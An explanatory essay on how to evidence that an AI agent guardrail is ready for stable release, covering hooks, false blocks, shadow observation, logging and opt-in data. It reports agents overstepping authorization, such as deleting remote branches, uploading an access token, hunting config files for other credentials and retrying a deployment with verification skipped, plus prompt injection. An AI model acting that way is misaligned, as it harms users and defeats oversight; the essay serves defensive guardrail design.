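# Evidence that an AI agent's guardrail is ready for stable release

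## What a guardrail does and what "stable" claims about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and calling other services. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's proposed actions or outputs and allows them, blocks them or asks a person. One reason to use one is that agents can overstep while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the AI company's incident log. One agent deleted branches on a remote code server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to restructure a production database.

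Guardrails make mistakes, and a developer who wants other people to rely on one has to tell them how often it is wrong. A stability claim is the developer's statement that a named version behaves acceptably in named programs and on named kinds of work.

### From proposed command to decision

Suppose an agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes the `/tmp/build` folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent passes the proposal to its host, the program in which the agent and the guardrail run. The host here is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but it could also be a chat gateway or an automated build job. The host stops at a hook, the point where it hands a proposed action to the guardrail and waits for a decision.

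Anthropic uses this command as an example in its documentation of hooks. Claude Code first applies two filters, one for shell commands and a narrower one for `rm` commands. A command such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, fails the narrower filter, so the guardrail never starts. The deletion passes both, so Claude Code starts the guardrail, a short script, and sends it the command as structured text. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns the decision "deny". Claude Code blocks the command and shows the agent the reason, and the agent carries on with its task. If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have ended without output. That does not count as approval, so Claude Code would have applied its ordinary permission rules.

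A guardrail can allow an action, block it, or ask a person. Claude Code also has "defer", which lets another program pause the agent and collect an answer through its own interface. If several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code follows the most restrictive. Asking needs the most machinery, because the request has to reach a person and the answer has to come back and determine whether the action runs. This whole path is called approval delivery.

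The example script looks only at the text of the command, so its block may have been wrong. If the user had asked for a clean rebuild, deleting `/tmp/build` was harmless and authorized, and the guardrail made a false block. If the agent had instead used a database command to empty a table of customer records, the script would have allowed it. That would have been a false allowance, which is a harmful or unauthorized action that the guardrail lets through. A guardrail can also interrupt a person over something that needed no approval. All three are false actions, meaning decisions that review finds wrong.

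More elaborate guardrails try to judge authorization directly. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether the user authorized them. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepared to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic says auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Unlike a search for `rm -rf`, a model can reach that conclusion, though it can also reach the wrong one.

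A guardrail runs in one of two modes. In enforcing mode, its decisions take effect. In observing mode, the host carries out the action regardless, and the log keeps a shadow observation, which is a record of what the guardrail would have decided on real work. *Maat* (2026), a design for checking the handoffs between several agents, calls these modes "intervene" and "warn" and recommends starting with "warn". *Language Boundary*, LanShanPi's documentation of a small guardrail plugin for the agent program OpenClaw, also recommends that users observe first, and that they begin enforcing after "a clean window". It doesn't specify how long the window should last or what would make it clean, and users would need to know both.

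### What "stable" means in software releases

A guardrail's developer will probably follow one of the existing software conventions for calling something stable. These conventions don't require much of the evidence that matters for a guardrail.

*Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, first written by GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner, gives version numbers a fixed meaning. A version has the form major.minor.patch. Developers raise the major number for changes that break compatibility, the minor number for compatible additions and the patch number for compatible bug fixes. While the major number is zero, anything may change at any time. Version 1.0.0 defines the public interface, meaning the commands, settings and formats on which other software depends. A pre-release version such as 1.0.0-beta may not yet meet its compatibility requirements.

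The evidence behind a 1.0.0 release is a declared interface and, in practice, use. Preston-Werner advises that software should probably already be at 1.0.0 if it is used in production or has a stable interface that users have come to depend on. Production use is a reason to adopt the number, not a test the software has to pass, and error rates play no part. A guardrail that wrongly blocked half of all harmless commands could properly be numbered 1.0.0 as long as its settings file kept the same format. Its next patch could also start blocking commands that 1.0.0 had allowed, since a patch corrects incorrect behaviour and the developer may decide that allowing them was incorrect.

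Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. Its *API Overview* distinguishes alpha, beta and stable interfaces by what users can count on, and its guide for contributors lists what a feature needs at each stage. The requirements include end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system as a user would, and conformance tests, which check that different installations behave alike.

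| Stage | Evidence Kubernetes asks for | What users can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Little: tests may be incomplete, and the interface need not have had a review | Off by default; may contain bugs; may disappear without notice |
| Beta | Complete end-to-end tests and a thorough interface review | The feature will survive, though details may change; not recommended for production |
| Stable | Conformance tests that the project's architecture group has approved | The interface stays available in later releases of the same major version |

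Field experience also counts. Kubernetes' *Moving Forward From Beta* (2020) named several releases of real-world use as the evidence behind a stable feature. A later Kubernetes rule, *KEP-5241* (2025), is stricter and treats a jump to permanent, stable status without field experience as irresponsible. Its only valid criterion for promotion is that developers have resolved every issue and gap that came up during beta. They may not make significant changes between beta and stable. The rule's checklist also requires at least two weeks without random test failures.

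This is a sensible standard for features whose failures people notice. People notice a false block because it stops their work, but a false allowance often goes unseen and so is never reported. Developers could therefore fix every reported issue while the guardrail still lets through a good share of the actions it exists to stop. Finding those errors takes a deliberate search, which neither convention requires.

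A limited search found no official body or standards organization that sets requirements for evidence that a guardrail is ready for stable release. The search did not cover the EU, ISO and UK texts themselves, or the pages of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a requirement may exist. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative early in 2026 and asked for comments on securing agent systems by March 9, so that work is at the stage of gathering views. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Sending a blocked handoff to a human reviewer can help meet that requirement, according to *Maat*, but installing a checker does not by itself amount to compliance. Requiring oversight is also different from setting a maximum error rate or a minimum period of observation.

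Developers set their own limits on error rates. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper by the developers of a production system, reports that the system's false blocks are below 1% and its false allowances below 2%. It adds that acceptable error rates depend on the application.

### The claim as an argument

A stability claim usually starts from a count: so many observed actions, so many wrong decisions. The count describes past work, often the developer's own. The claim concerns other people's work in the future. Given a limit that the developer has declared acceptable, and a count that falls within it, six premises have to hold before one supports the other:

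1. The observed work resembles the work of the intended users.
2. The logged decisions are those the guardrail would make when enforcing.
3. Reviewers found the wrong decisions and labelled them correctly.
4. There were enough independent observations.
5. Blocks and approvals take effect on every named host.
6. The released version is the one the developer observed.

An invented case shows how each premise can fail on its own. A team claims that version 1.0.0 of its guardrail wrongly blocks at most 1 in 200 harmless commands (0.5%), and that its blocks and approval requests work on two named hosts, a coding tool and an overnight build job. The log holds 6,000 commands, all in fact harmless. In each variation below, one premise is false and the other five are true, but the log still looks fine.

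Testing on unrepresentative work is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of harmless deletions and makes no other false blocks. Deletions make up 2% of the team's own commands, so the log shows 6 false blocks in 6,000 commands, or 0.1%. The intended users clear out old storage, and deletions make up 30% of their commands. The log is accurate, but these users will have 1.5% of their commands falsely blocked, three times the declared limit.

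Now suppose the work is typical, but the team produces its log by running the guardrail each night over the transcripts of finished sessions. The transcripts include the result of each command, so the guardrail allows certain deletions because the results show that they removed only temporary files. At the hook, those results do not exist yet, and the same guardrail blocks the deletions. The log therefore records as allowed some deletions that would be blocked for users.

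Labeling errors are harder to notice. Suppose the guardrail blocks 60 of the 6,000 commands. The developer who wrote the rules reviews the blocks with the guardrail's reasoning next to each one, is persuaded by it, and marks 40 as correct. The reported false-block rate is then 20 in 6,000, or 0.33%. But users had authorized all 60 commands, so the true rate is 1%. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a similar review. The developers of a guardrail called Nous observed it on 30,204 calls before making it the primary check, and the first author reviewed the disputed decisions while able to see what Nous had decided. The paper itself warns of confirmation bias. The labels may be correct, but a reader has no independent way to tell.

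Six thousand observations can also provide little more evidence than a few dozen. Suppose the build job ran the same 40 commands 150 times, and the guardrail allowed them all. Even if the 40 are a random sample of users' commands, the repeats add almost no evidence, because a guardrail that applies fixed rules gives the same answer each time. A guardrail that wrongly blocked 5% of commands, ten times the limit, would still have about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of wrongly blocking none of the 40.

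The claim can be false about a host even when the guardrail decides correctly. Suppose the guardrail correctly asks for approval of a harmless command during the overnight build. The person who would have approved it is asleep, so the job waits until it reaches its time limit and the command never runs. Approval requests therefore don't work on one of the two hosts the claim names. Hosts also differ in ways that are easy to miss. GitHub's cloud agent ignores hook entries written for PowerShell, a command shell common on Windows, and OpenAI's Codex doesn't run hooks outside managed settings until someone has reviewed and trusted them.

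The last premise can fail if the team changes the guardrail just before release. Suppose the team observes version 0.9.4 for four weeks and finds nothing wrong. It then hears that an agent at another company changed a production server without permission, so it adds a rule that blocks any command containing "prod" and releases the result as 1.0.0 that afternoon, without observing it. The new rule also blocks every command that mentions a folder called "products". Under SemVer, the contents of a released version must never change, but this helps only if the version number covers everything that affects the guardrail's decisions. If a guardrail calls a language model on a remote server or reads rules that each user writes, its decisions can change while its version number stays the same.

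### Resistance to attack and usefulness

Even a sound stability claim doesn't establish that the guardrail withstands deliberate attack. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and exceed what the user authorized. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic does not currently see this in practice. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier, the model that makes the decisions, for overeagerness and honest mistakes.

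Those two arise in ordinary work, so developers can estimate how often they occur from a log of that work. Most users might accept a guardrail that wrongly allows one ordinary command in 10,000, but an attacker who learns which command it is will use it every time. Resistance to attack therefore needs its own tests. Anthropic measured all three separately for auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine of them) and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. A developer who quoted only the 0.4% would report friction accurately but leave out missed actions, whether honest or hostile. *Persona Guardrail* evaluated its system against malicious users and requests outside the agent's domain, so its rates do not apply to a well-meaning agent that misreads an instruction.

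A guardrail can be stable without being useful. One that never fires makes no false blocks or needless approval requests, and on work that contains no harmful actions it makes no false allowances either. It can therefore satisfy all six premises and deserve to be called stable, even though deleting it would change nothing. With no alerts in the log, it looks the same as a good guardrail that had nothing to catch. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), an observer that looks for signs of fabricated text in an agent's output ran in shadow for 26 days without an alert. A separate offline test, in which it passed all six defence cases, suggests that it could have caught something.

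A guardrail also defeats its purpose if it asks for approval too often. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) argues that a policy that sends many low-risk actions to people is safe only in a narrow sense, because teams start to approve mechanically or go around the check. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely considered, but at that rate people probably don't read every request.

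A guardrail's value also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions. The company considers it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully.

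## Observing decisions without enforcing them

A developer can learn how a guardrail would treat real work before anyone depends on it, by running it on that work without enforcing its decisions. Operating systems, browsers, web firewalls and hospitals have used this method for years, and their experience shows what the logs can leave out. The hardest gap to close is that an agent does something else after a guardrail blocks an action, and logs of unblocked work don't show what that would have been.

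### From the hook to the log

Suppose again that an agent proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, this time with the guardrail in observing mode.

1. The host pauses at the hook and hands the command to the guardrail, exactly as it would under enforcement.
2. The guardrail applies its usual rules to its usual inputs and reaches a decision, here "block".
3. It writes a record of the command, the decision, the reason and its own version.
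4. It returns no decision, and the host proceeds as if the guardrail were not installed.
5. The command runs or fails, and the software adds the outcome to the record.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because returning no decision is different from returning "allow". Returning no decision leaves Claude Code's ordinary permission rules in force. An observing guardrail that always returned "allow" could suppress prompts users would otherwise see, weakening their protection and changing the work it was supposed to observe.

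The agent must not learn of the decision either. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, which documents rules for what people may create or change in a cluster of machines, offers two responses that don't deny the request. "Audit" writes a rule failure into the log, and "Warn" sends it to whoever made the request. An agent that made the request might read the warning and change course, so only "Audit" would produce a shadow observation.

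Guardrails can also crash or time out. Some block when they fail, so the log should count their failures during observation as would-be blocks. A developer who leaves these failures out will report fewer interruptions than users will experience.

### What each record needs

| Field | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Run, position in the run, and time | To see which decisions belong to one task and what came before them |
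| Host and its version | Hosts differ in what they pass to a hook |
| Proposed action, with secrets removed | To judge whether it was harmful |
| Other inputs to the decision, such as the user's messages | To judge whether the user authorized it |
| Decision and reason, or the error | To find the rule behind a mistake |
| Versions of the guardrail, its rules and any model it calls | To tie the decision to the software on release |
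| Mode at that moment | To separate shadow observations from real blocks |
| What actually happened | The host or a person may have stopped the action anyway |
| Reviewer's verdict and its origin | To know how far to trust the label |

Older systems already log several of these. *Denials for Permissive Domains*, a page in Red Hat's Linux documentation, shows a sample record of a denial with the entry `success=yes`, which means that the access went ahead. Chrome for Developers' *Monitor your web application with the Reporting API* reproduces a browser's report of a rule violation, in which one field gives the mode and another the full text of the policy. A copy of the policy is better than a version number if users can edit the rules. For a long rule file, a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, would be enough.

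The log has to include allowed actions as well as would-be blocks. If it records only blocks, reviewers can't calculate the false-block rate, because 12 false blocks could be out of 600 harmless actions (2%) or 60,000 (0.02%). They also can't find any false allowances, since those are all among the allowed actions.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance on giving automated agents more autonomy in steps, recommends saving each prediction when the decision is made and warns against reconstructing it from logs afterwards. It also recommends recording the source of each later correction, including whether a person or a program made it, because not every edit is trustworthy evidence that the first decision was wrong.

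Such detailed records are sensitive. The guardrail plugin Language Boundary stores redacted parameters, session and sender identifiers, and information about the files and services that an action targets. Its developer, LanShanPi, says the records stay on the user's machine unless the user backs up, syncs or shares them, but acknowledges that the redaction is imperfect. Collecting such records from other people requires their consent.

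### Replays, previews and limited releases

Developers have several other ways to try out a guardrail or an agent before full release, and some of them have confusingly similar names.

| Method | Source of the actions | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow observation | Live work | They run as usual, whatever the guardrail decides |
| Replay | Records of finished work | Nothing runs; the guardrail only decides |
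| Preview of proposed writes | Live work | The host holds them back and shows them to a person |
| GitHub's "shadow evaluation" | Live or live-like work | They run, but on a safe substitute target |
| Limited release | Live work of a few users | The guardrail's decisions take effect |

Using replay, a developer can run two versions of a guardrail over the same 10,000 past actions in an afternoon and look only at the decisions that differ. It is hard to give the guardrail exactly what it would have had at the hook, because the developer has to remove later results from the transcript, and folders that existed at the time may be gone. Medical researchers have the same trouble with old patient records. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for putting predictive models into hospital record systems, notes that researchers sometimes select past patients by criteria that nobody could have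 known at the time of prediction. Running the model silently on current patients can expose the mistake.

How much this matters depends on the guardrail. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and the results of its actions from auto mode's classifier, partly so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A complete transcript contains all the input such a classifier uses, so a careful replay should produce decisions close to the live ones. A guardrail that checks the state of the disk before deciding is much harder to replay.

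A preview, which GitHub calls "staged" mode, holds back an agent's proposed changes for review. It suits a job that ends in one proposal, such as a comment on a bug report, better than a long task, where the agent's next step often depends on the last one having happened.

GitHub uses "shadow evaluation" to mean something different from shadow observation. Its documentation covers agents that run as automated jobs on code repositories and write to them. If a preview is not enough, the team lets the agent carry out its writes in full on a disposable repository, where they can do no harm. This tests the write path, for instance whether permissions hold across repositories or whether two jobs running at once create the same item twice. In shadow observation, the agent's actions have real consequences but the guardrail's decisions are not enforced. A team could therefore observe thousands of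 correct decisions without testing whether the host stops an action when the guardrail blocks it. GitHub's method is the better model for that test.

A limited release enforces the guardrail for a small group of users. It is the only method in the table that can block their ordinary work, and mistaken blocks delay them.

### Older uses of the method

SELinux, a security component of Linux, checks whether each program may use each file or service. In permissive mode, it allows accesses it would otherwise deny and logs them, but it logs each denial only once, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*. Smalley (2018), an SELinux maintainer, explained in the mailing-list reply *Re: SELinux logging problem* that this is deliberate and keeps repeats from flooding the log. After the first denial, later ones that use the same cache entry leave no record until someone reloads the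 policy or switches modes. The logging system can also drop records under heavy load, though it should report the loss. Permissive mode is therefore useful for finding which accesses a policy would deny, but not for measuring how often it would deny them. To measure a guardrail's error rate, its developer has to count the repeats.

Dry-run policies in Kubernetes have a different gap. Gatekeeper, an add-on that checks a cluster against an organization's rules, has a "dryrun" setting for each rule. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* explains that a rule with this setting lists the resources that break it but blocks nothing. Gatekeeper finds some of these violations through a periodic audit of whatever exists in the cluster, by default every 60 seconds. Open Policy Agent's documentation for version 3.8 says that a rule's status shows only the latest audit and by default lists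 at most 20 violations, although the total remains correct. The audit can't find a resource that appeared and vanished between two checks. It would miss many of an agent's actions for the same reason, since an upload or a deletion may leave nothing behind to inspect, so a guardrail's record needs to come from the hook.

A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which a page may load scripts and other content. In report-only mode, the browser loads everything and reports what the policy would have blocked. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* warns that this setting has no effect without a reporting address. A site that omits the address therefore gets the same empty log as one whose policy would have blocked nothing. Browsers also ignore the "sandbox" rule in this mode, so report-only use cannot test it.

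Dropbox ran its policy in report-only mode for months before it began to block. Akhawe (2015), in *[CSP] On Reporting and Filtering*, says that the volume of irrelevant reports made the standard mechanism unusable. Most of the noise came from browser extensions that insert their own scripts into pages. Dropbox couldn't control these, so it couldn't follow the usual advice to wait until the reports stop. Its engineers wrote filters instead. One discarded every report that mentioned a large content-delivery network, because Dropbox didn't use it. A site that used the network and copied the filter would have discarded reports of its own broken pages, and Akhawe tells readers to check for this. A developer who filters a guardrail's log should likewise publish the filters and the number of records they removed.

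Web firewalls come closer to what a guardrail needs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a firewall whose rules can run in count mode, which records each request a rule matches without changing how the firewall handles it. Customers can also log the requests the firewall evaluates, including those that match nothing, so they can calculate the share that a rule matches. Count mode can't determine whether a match was a real attack or a legitimate request with an unusual web address. AWS leaves that judgment to people and advises them to check the matches for false positives before they switch any rule to blocking.

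The clearest case of live observation overturning an earlier result comes from medicine. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians can't see them. *The silent trial* (2022) reports on a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is caused by an obstruction. In the silent trial, the model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

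Hospitals can often check a prediction by waiting for the outcome, which gives them a large advantage over developers of guardrails. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent deployment at GOSH, a children's hospital in London. Over six months in 2024, the software predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions and stored the predictions without showing them to clinicians. The researchers then compared the predictions with how long the patients stayed. No comparable event shows whether a user had authorized a deletion, so somebody has to review the guardrail's decision.

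Hospitals have not agreed on how to run these trials either. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles, included 75, and found no formal guidelines and wide variation in what researchers meant by "silent trial".

### Language Boundary's four phases

Language Boundary applies the method to an agent. It classifies each action by its effect, target and risk, writes an audit record, and moves from observation to enforcement in phases. Another version of its readme, *OpenClaw Language Boundary* on ClawHub, the site that distributes the plugin, gives the length of the "clean window" before enforcement.

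| Phase | What it enforces | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Nothing broadly; it records | 7–30 clean days, no recent failures, no noise from unknown tools, and a review of sample records |
| Guided | A vetted set of high-risk actions | 14 clean days without disruptive false positives |
| Strict | Broader approval requirements | The operator's own decision |
| Force | Production or compliance use | Explicit confirmation by a user or administrator |

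The plugin advances by itself only if the user changes a setting, and then only from observe to guided. The observing phase has already helped the developer find potential false actions, in this case blocks or approval requests for harmless tool uses, without disrupting users. After calibration, the plugin classed several of OpenClaw's core tools as low-risk when an agent uses them safely, including for listing running processes and updating a plan. Killing a process remained high-risk.

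The conditions are still loose. The requirement of seven clean days sets no minimum number of actions, so it might cover thousands on a busy machine but only a few dozen on an idle one. The plugin's status card, a summary for the operator, also omits tool failures more than 24 hours old by default, so that they do not hold up an upgrade forever. An operator who checks the card only on the seventh day could miss failures from the first five. ClawHub's page describes the plugin as "stable and reusable", but it gives no error rates, and the default phase avoids broad blocking, so a user cannot tell from that description what will happen in the guided phase.

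### How a real block changes the run

In observing mode, the agent continues as though it had permission, so it never receives the denials it would get under enforcement. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as the result of that action, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. In headless mode, which has no interface for asking the user, it ends the process. Anthropic says that a false block therefore means a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way.

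In an invented example, an agent downloads an unfamiliar project from the internet, runs its installer, starts the program and runs its update script. Without enforcement, the guardrail allows the download and logs that it would block the other three steps. Under enforcement, it blocks the installer, and the agent instead uses a package that the user's project already lists. The agent never reaches the other two steps, so the three logged blocks correspond to one actual block.

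In the second run, an agent deletes three old build folders at different points in a long task. Under enforcement, the guardrail blocks the first deletion. The agent tries a different command to delete the folder, the guardrail blocks that too, and the agent moves on. The same thing happens with the other two folders, making six real blocks in total. If the agent tried a third command at the first folder, Claude Code would stop the session there, with most of the task undone.

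Applying the denial limits to the shadow log gives the wrong prediction for both runs. The first log has three would-be blocks in a row, so a developer would predict a stop that never happens. In the second log the would-be blocks are far apart, so the developer would miss a stop that a persistent agent would cause.

The rate of false stops depends heavily on how the agent reacts to a denial. Let *p* be the chance that the guardrail falsely blocks a fresh action, and *q* the chance that it also blocks the agent's next proposal after a denial. The chance that a fresh action begins a series of three denials is then roughly *p* × *q*². If *p* is 0.4%, the false-block rate Anthropic measured, and denials are independent, *q* is also 0.4% and such a stop would begin about once in 16 million actions. But an agent that has just had a deletion blocked will often propose something similar. If *q*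 is 20%, a stop would begin about once in 6,250 actions, and if *q* is 50%, about once in 1,000. The same shadow log is compatible with all three rates, because it contains evidence about *p* and almost none about *q*.

The share of observed runs with at least one would-be block is a fair estimate of the share that enforcement would interrupt. Observed and enforced runs are the same up to the first would-be block because the guardrail has not yet interfered with either. If a log of 1,000 runs contains 90 would-be blocks spread over 30 runs, enforcement would interrupt about 3% of runs, although the total number of blocks under enforcement might be 30 or 200. The estimate assumes that one run does not alter the next, for example by deleting files the later run would have needed, and that the guardrail doesn't slow the host enough to change what the agent does. A developer should report this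 share alongside the count of blocks.

Enforcing blocks can also lead to false allowances that no shadow log contains. Two cases in Anthropic's incident log show how agents respond to obstacles. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another had a deployment fail a preliminary check and retried it with an option that skips verification. These obstacles were ordinary errors, but an agent might respond to a guardrail's block in the same way. If the guardrail wrongly allows the workaround, any resulting harm would not have occurred without the block.

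The older systems have milder versions of the problem. Red Hat describes a program that stops under enforcement when SELinux denies it access to a directory. In permissive mode, the same program goes on to read the files inside, and SELinux logs a denial for each. AWS warns that count mode generally produces more matches than production, because a counted request continues to later rules that it would not reach if blocked. A guardrail with several rules can have this fault too, and its developer can avoid it by recording which rule would have decided first. That record doesn't show how the agent would react to a block. *DEPLOYR* makes the equivalent point about medicine, where the final test of a model is the effect of using it rather than the accuracy of its predictions. For a guardrail, that test requires some runs with real blocks, on disposable copies or with a few users, before the developer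 turns on enforcement for everyone.

### Harm during observation

An observing guardrail can correctly detect that an agent is about to wipe a production database and log the word "block" without stopping the agent. Critics can fairly ask why anyone should run such a guardrail.

The answer depends partly on what protection existed before. If there was none, the database would have been lost anyway, though its owner may still object that the developer already had software that would have saved it. If the team turned off a working protection to observe it, the team caused the exposure. AWS's *Testing and tuning* warns that a customer who changes a rule from blocking requests to counting them, to get rid of a false positive, also lets in the attacks that the rule used to stop. Existing protections should therefore stay on while a new guardrail only observes.

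It is better to enforce the clear-cut prohibitions from the start and only observe the rest. The older systems allow this mixture. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains how to make a single process permissive while SELinux keeps enforcing everywhere else. Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper* shows one rule that denies in tests before deployment but only warns in the live cluster, which limits the damage if the rule is faulty.

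For an agent, a prohibition is clear-cut if the guardrail can apply it from the action alone, the harm would be serious and hard to undo, and the intended users have almost no legitimate reason for the action. Sending a private key to an unknown address probably qualifies, but deleting branches on a remote server does not, because whether that is acceptable depends on what the user asked for. Language Boundary's guided phase follows the same idea but applies it more broadly. Its high-risk set includes all unknown tools and all writes to external services, even posting a comment the user asked for.

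When a team enforces some rules and only observes the others, every real block changes the rest of its run, so the team has to mark the blocks in the log and gather separate evidence for the enforced rules, perhaps from replays. Harmful actions that take judgment to recognize will also continue to run. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a team that observes 20,000 actions should expect about two harmful ones, and clear-cut rules may catch only one of them. The people whose work is under observation should know this in advance, because someone who has just installed a guardrail will naturally assume that it is protecting them, and with Language Boundary's default settings it mostly keeps a log.

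## Opt-in observation and representative workflows

Few developers do every kind of work their users will do, so most need shadow observations from other people. An agent's log reveals a lot about those people, so observation should be opt-in. But the people who agree may work differently from the people who later install the guardrail, so the observations may not be representative.

### What an agent's log gives away

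The proposed command and the conversation that led to it may contain unreleased code, passwords or the names of internal servers. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) reports strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records from the raw logs of 45 real coding-agent sessions. The 1,326 records came from 16 of the sessions. Some of the strings may not be real credentials, but 208 were high-confidence matches for access tokens, with only five distinct tokens among them.

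The log may also contain information about people who never opted in. A bug report can quote a customer's email, and a chat gateway passes on messages from people who may not know a guardrail is installed. A participant can't consent on behalf of customers or an employer, so developers should ask participants to get their employer's permission and to exclude any project or channel they have no right to share.

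The designers of the Go programming language first planned to collect usage reports by default and let users opt out. In *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry*, Cox (2023) explains why he made the system opt-in instead. Many users were happy with the default because the reports contained so little, but others told him they would gladly turn the system on themselves and would turn it off if it was on by default. He also worried that other projects would cite Go's careful opt-out system to justify careless ones. The case for asking first is much stronger for a guardrail, because its log can hold whole commands and conversations, while Go's reports consist mostly of counters.

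### What participants should know before they agree

Recording data and sharing it are separate decisions. According to the Go project's *Go Telemetry*, the tools keep data on the user's computer by default, and users can run one command to turn on uploading or another to stop all collection. Users can also view the local data, according to the project's privacy notice of April 2023. A guardrail's developer could offer the same choices, but even local recording should be off by default, because a file of commands can end up in a backup, and an agent that reads the file would learn what the guardrail decided.

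Before people agree, a notice should cover:

- what the guardrail records, with a sample record from a realistic task
- that the guardrail will not stop harmful actions while it only observes
- whether records leave the machine, and whether employees, outside reviewers or another company's language model will read them
- any other use of the records, such as training a model
- the date by which the developer will delete them
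- how to pause or withdraw, and what happens to records already shared

One person suggested that Go make reporting opt-in and then collect much more, including the details of every command. Cox refused because the Go team didn't need those details for its decisions and he would have been embarrassed to defend collecting them. A guardrail's developer does need the command, and can explain why. Collecting the full contents of every file the agent opened would be harder to defend.

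### Redaction, retention and withdrawal

Removing secrets before the software writes a record is safer than cleaning the log afterwards. Khan and K S built a prototype that first keeps only an approved list of fields for each type of event, then scans the remaining text for credentials and replaces each with a placeholder that names its type. The resulting log contained no credential matches. But by default the prototype also drops prompts, commands and tool output, and without those a reviewer can't tell whether a user authorized a deletion.

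A guardrail's log therefore has to keep some free text, and scanning won't catch everything sensitive in it, because a customer's name or a password made of ordinary words has no recognizable format. LanShanPi advises users of Language Boundary in highly sensitive environments to review where the plugin stores its records and to disable the audit if necessary. That is sensible, but the log will then contain less of the work where mistakes do the most harm.

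Redaction can also hide the evidence of a false allowance. If an agent uploads an access token and the log omits the token, the upload looks harmless. A placeholder such as "[access token]" shows the reviewer what kind of data was uploaded. Replacing server names with consistent labels lets a reviewer see that the user asked about server A and the agent changed server B.

Developers should delete the text of the records on a fixed date, soon after reviewers have settled their verdicts. They can keep the decision, verdict, kind of work and software version for longer. Any outside review has to happen before the deletion, because afterward nobody can recheck a disputed verdict or replay the actions through a new version.

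The measured false-block rate can change when participants withdraw their data. Suppose 20 participants supply 12,000 harmless actions, of which the guardrail would have falsely blocked 24, or 0.2%. Two participants who manage servers then withdraw, as they are entitled to, which removes 3,000 actions and 15 of the false blocks. The rate in the remaining log is 9 in 9,000, or 0.1%, although the guardrail is no better. A developer should report how many people withdrew and what kind of work they did. The developer may also keep the counts of their actions and false blocks, without the underlying text, if the original notice said this would happen.

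The same thing happens on a smaller scale when participants can remove individual records before sharing a log. They will probably remove the ones that involve secrets or production systems, so the software should count the removals.

### How volunteers differ from later users

Cox had heard that opt-in rates can be as low as a few percent, and would have been happy with 10%. He said even 1% of an estimated three million Go installations would give fairly accurate data if opting in were uncorrelated with the quantity being measured. But he listed reasons to expect a correlation. The Go team would recruit through its graphical installer, its blog, its surveys and a popular code editor, so people who used those would be more likely to join. People who installed Go through a package manager might never see the invitation, which could leave Linux and Mac users underrepresented.

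He also argued that if 10,000 visible systems all work properly, a problem affecting 5% of all systems is incredibly unlikely. That holds only under the same condition, because a fault confined to package-manager installations could affect far more than 5% of users and never appear among the volunteers.

Volunteers for a guardrail trial may differ from other users in ways that bias the results. People who care about safety may give their agents clearer instructions, which makes authorization easier to judge and would make the guardrail look better than it is. Others may volunteer because their agents work on production systems and have already caused trouble, which might make the guardrail look worse than it is.

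The users can also change after the measurement. Until August 2026, people who used Claude Code's auto mode had chosen it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. For scheduled runs, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the user doesn't select a permission mode, and that a new session on Anthropic's cloud normally begins in auto mode with nobody watching. An error rate measured among people who chose auto mode may not apply to people who got it by default.

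A developer can describe how participants differ from the intended users by reporting who dropped out at each stage and comparing those who remain with the intended users. The developer might write, "We invited 400 people; 38 agreed, 31 supplied records and 2 later withdrew. Of the remaining 29, 24 used macOS, compared with about half of our downloads. One participant supplied 40% of the actions." Cox planned to check Go's data against its developer survey. A small project without a survey could use its download counts or ask new users a few questions at installation.

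This comparison won't show some differences, such as how clearly people write instructions. One rough check is to compare participants who agreed immediately with those who needed a reminder. If the guardrail makes more mistakes for the second group, it may well make even more for people who never agreed.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

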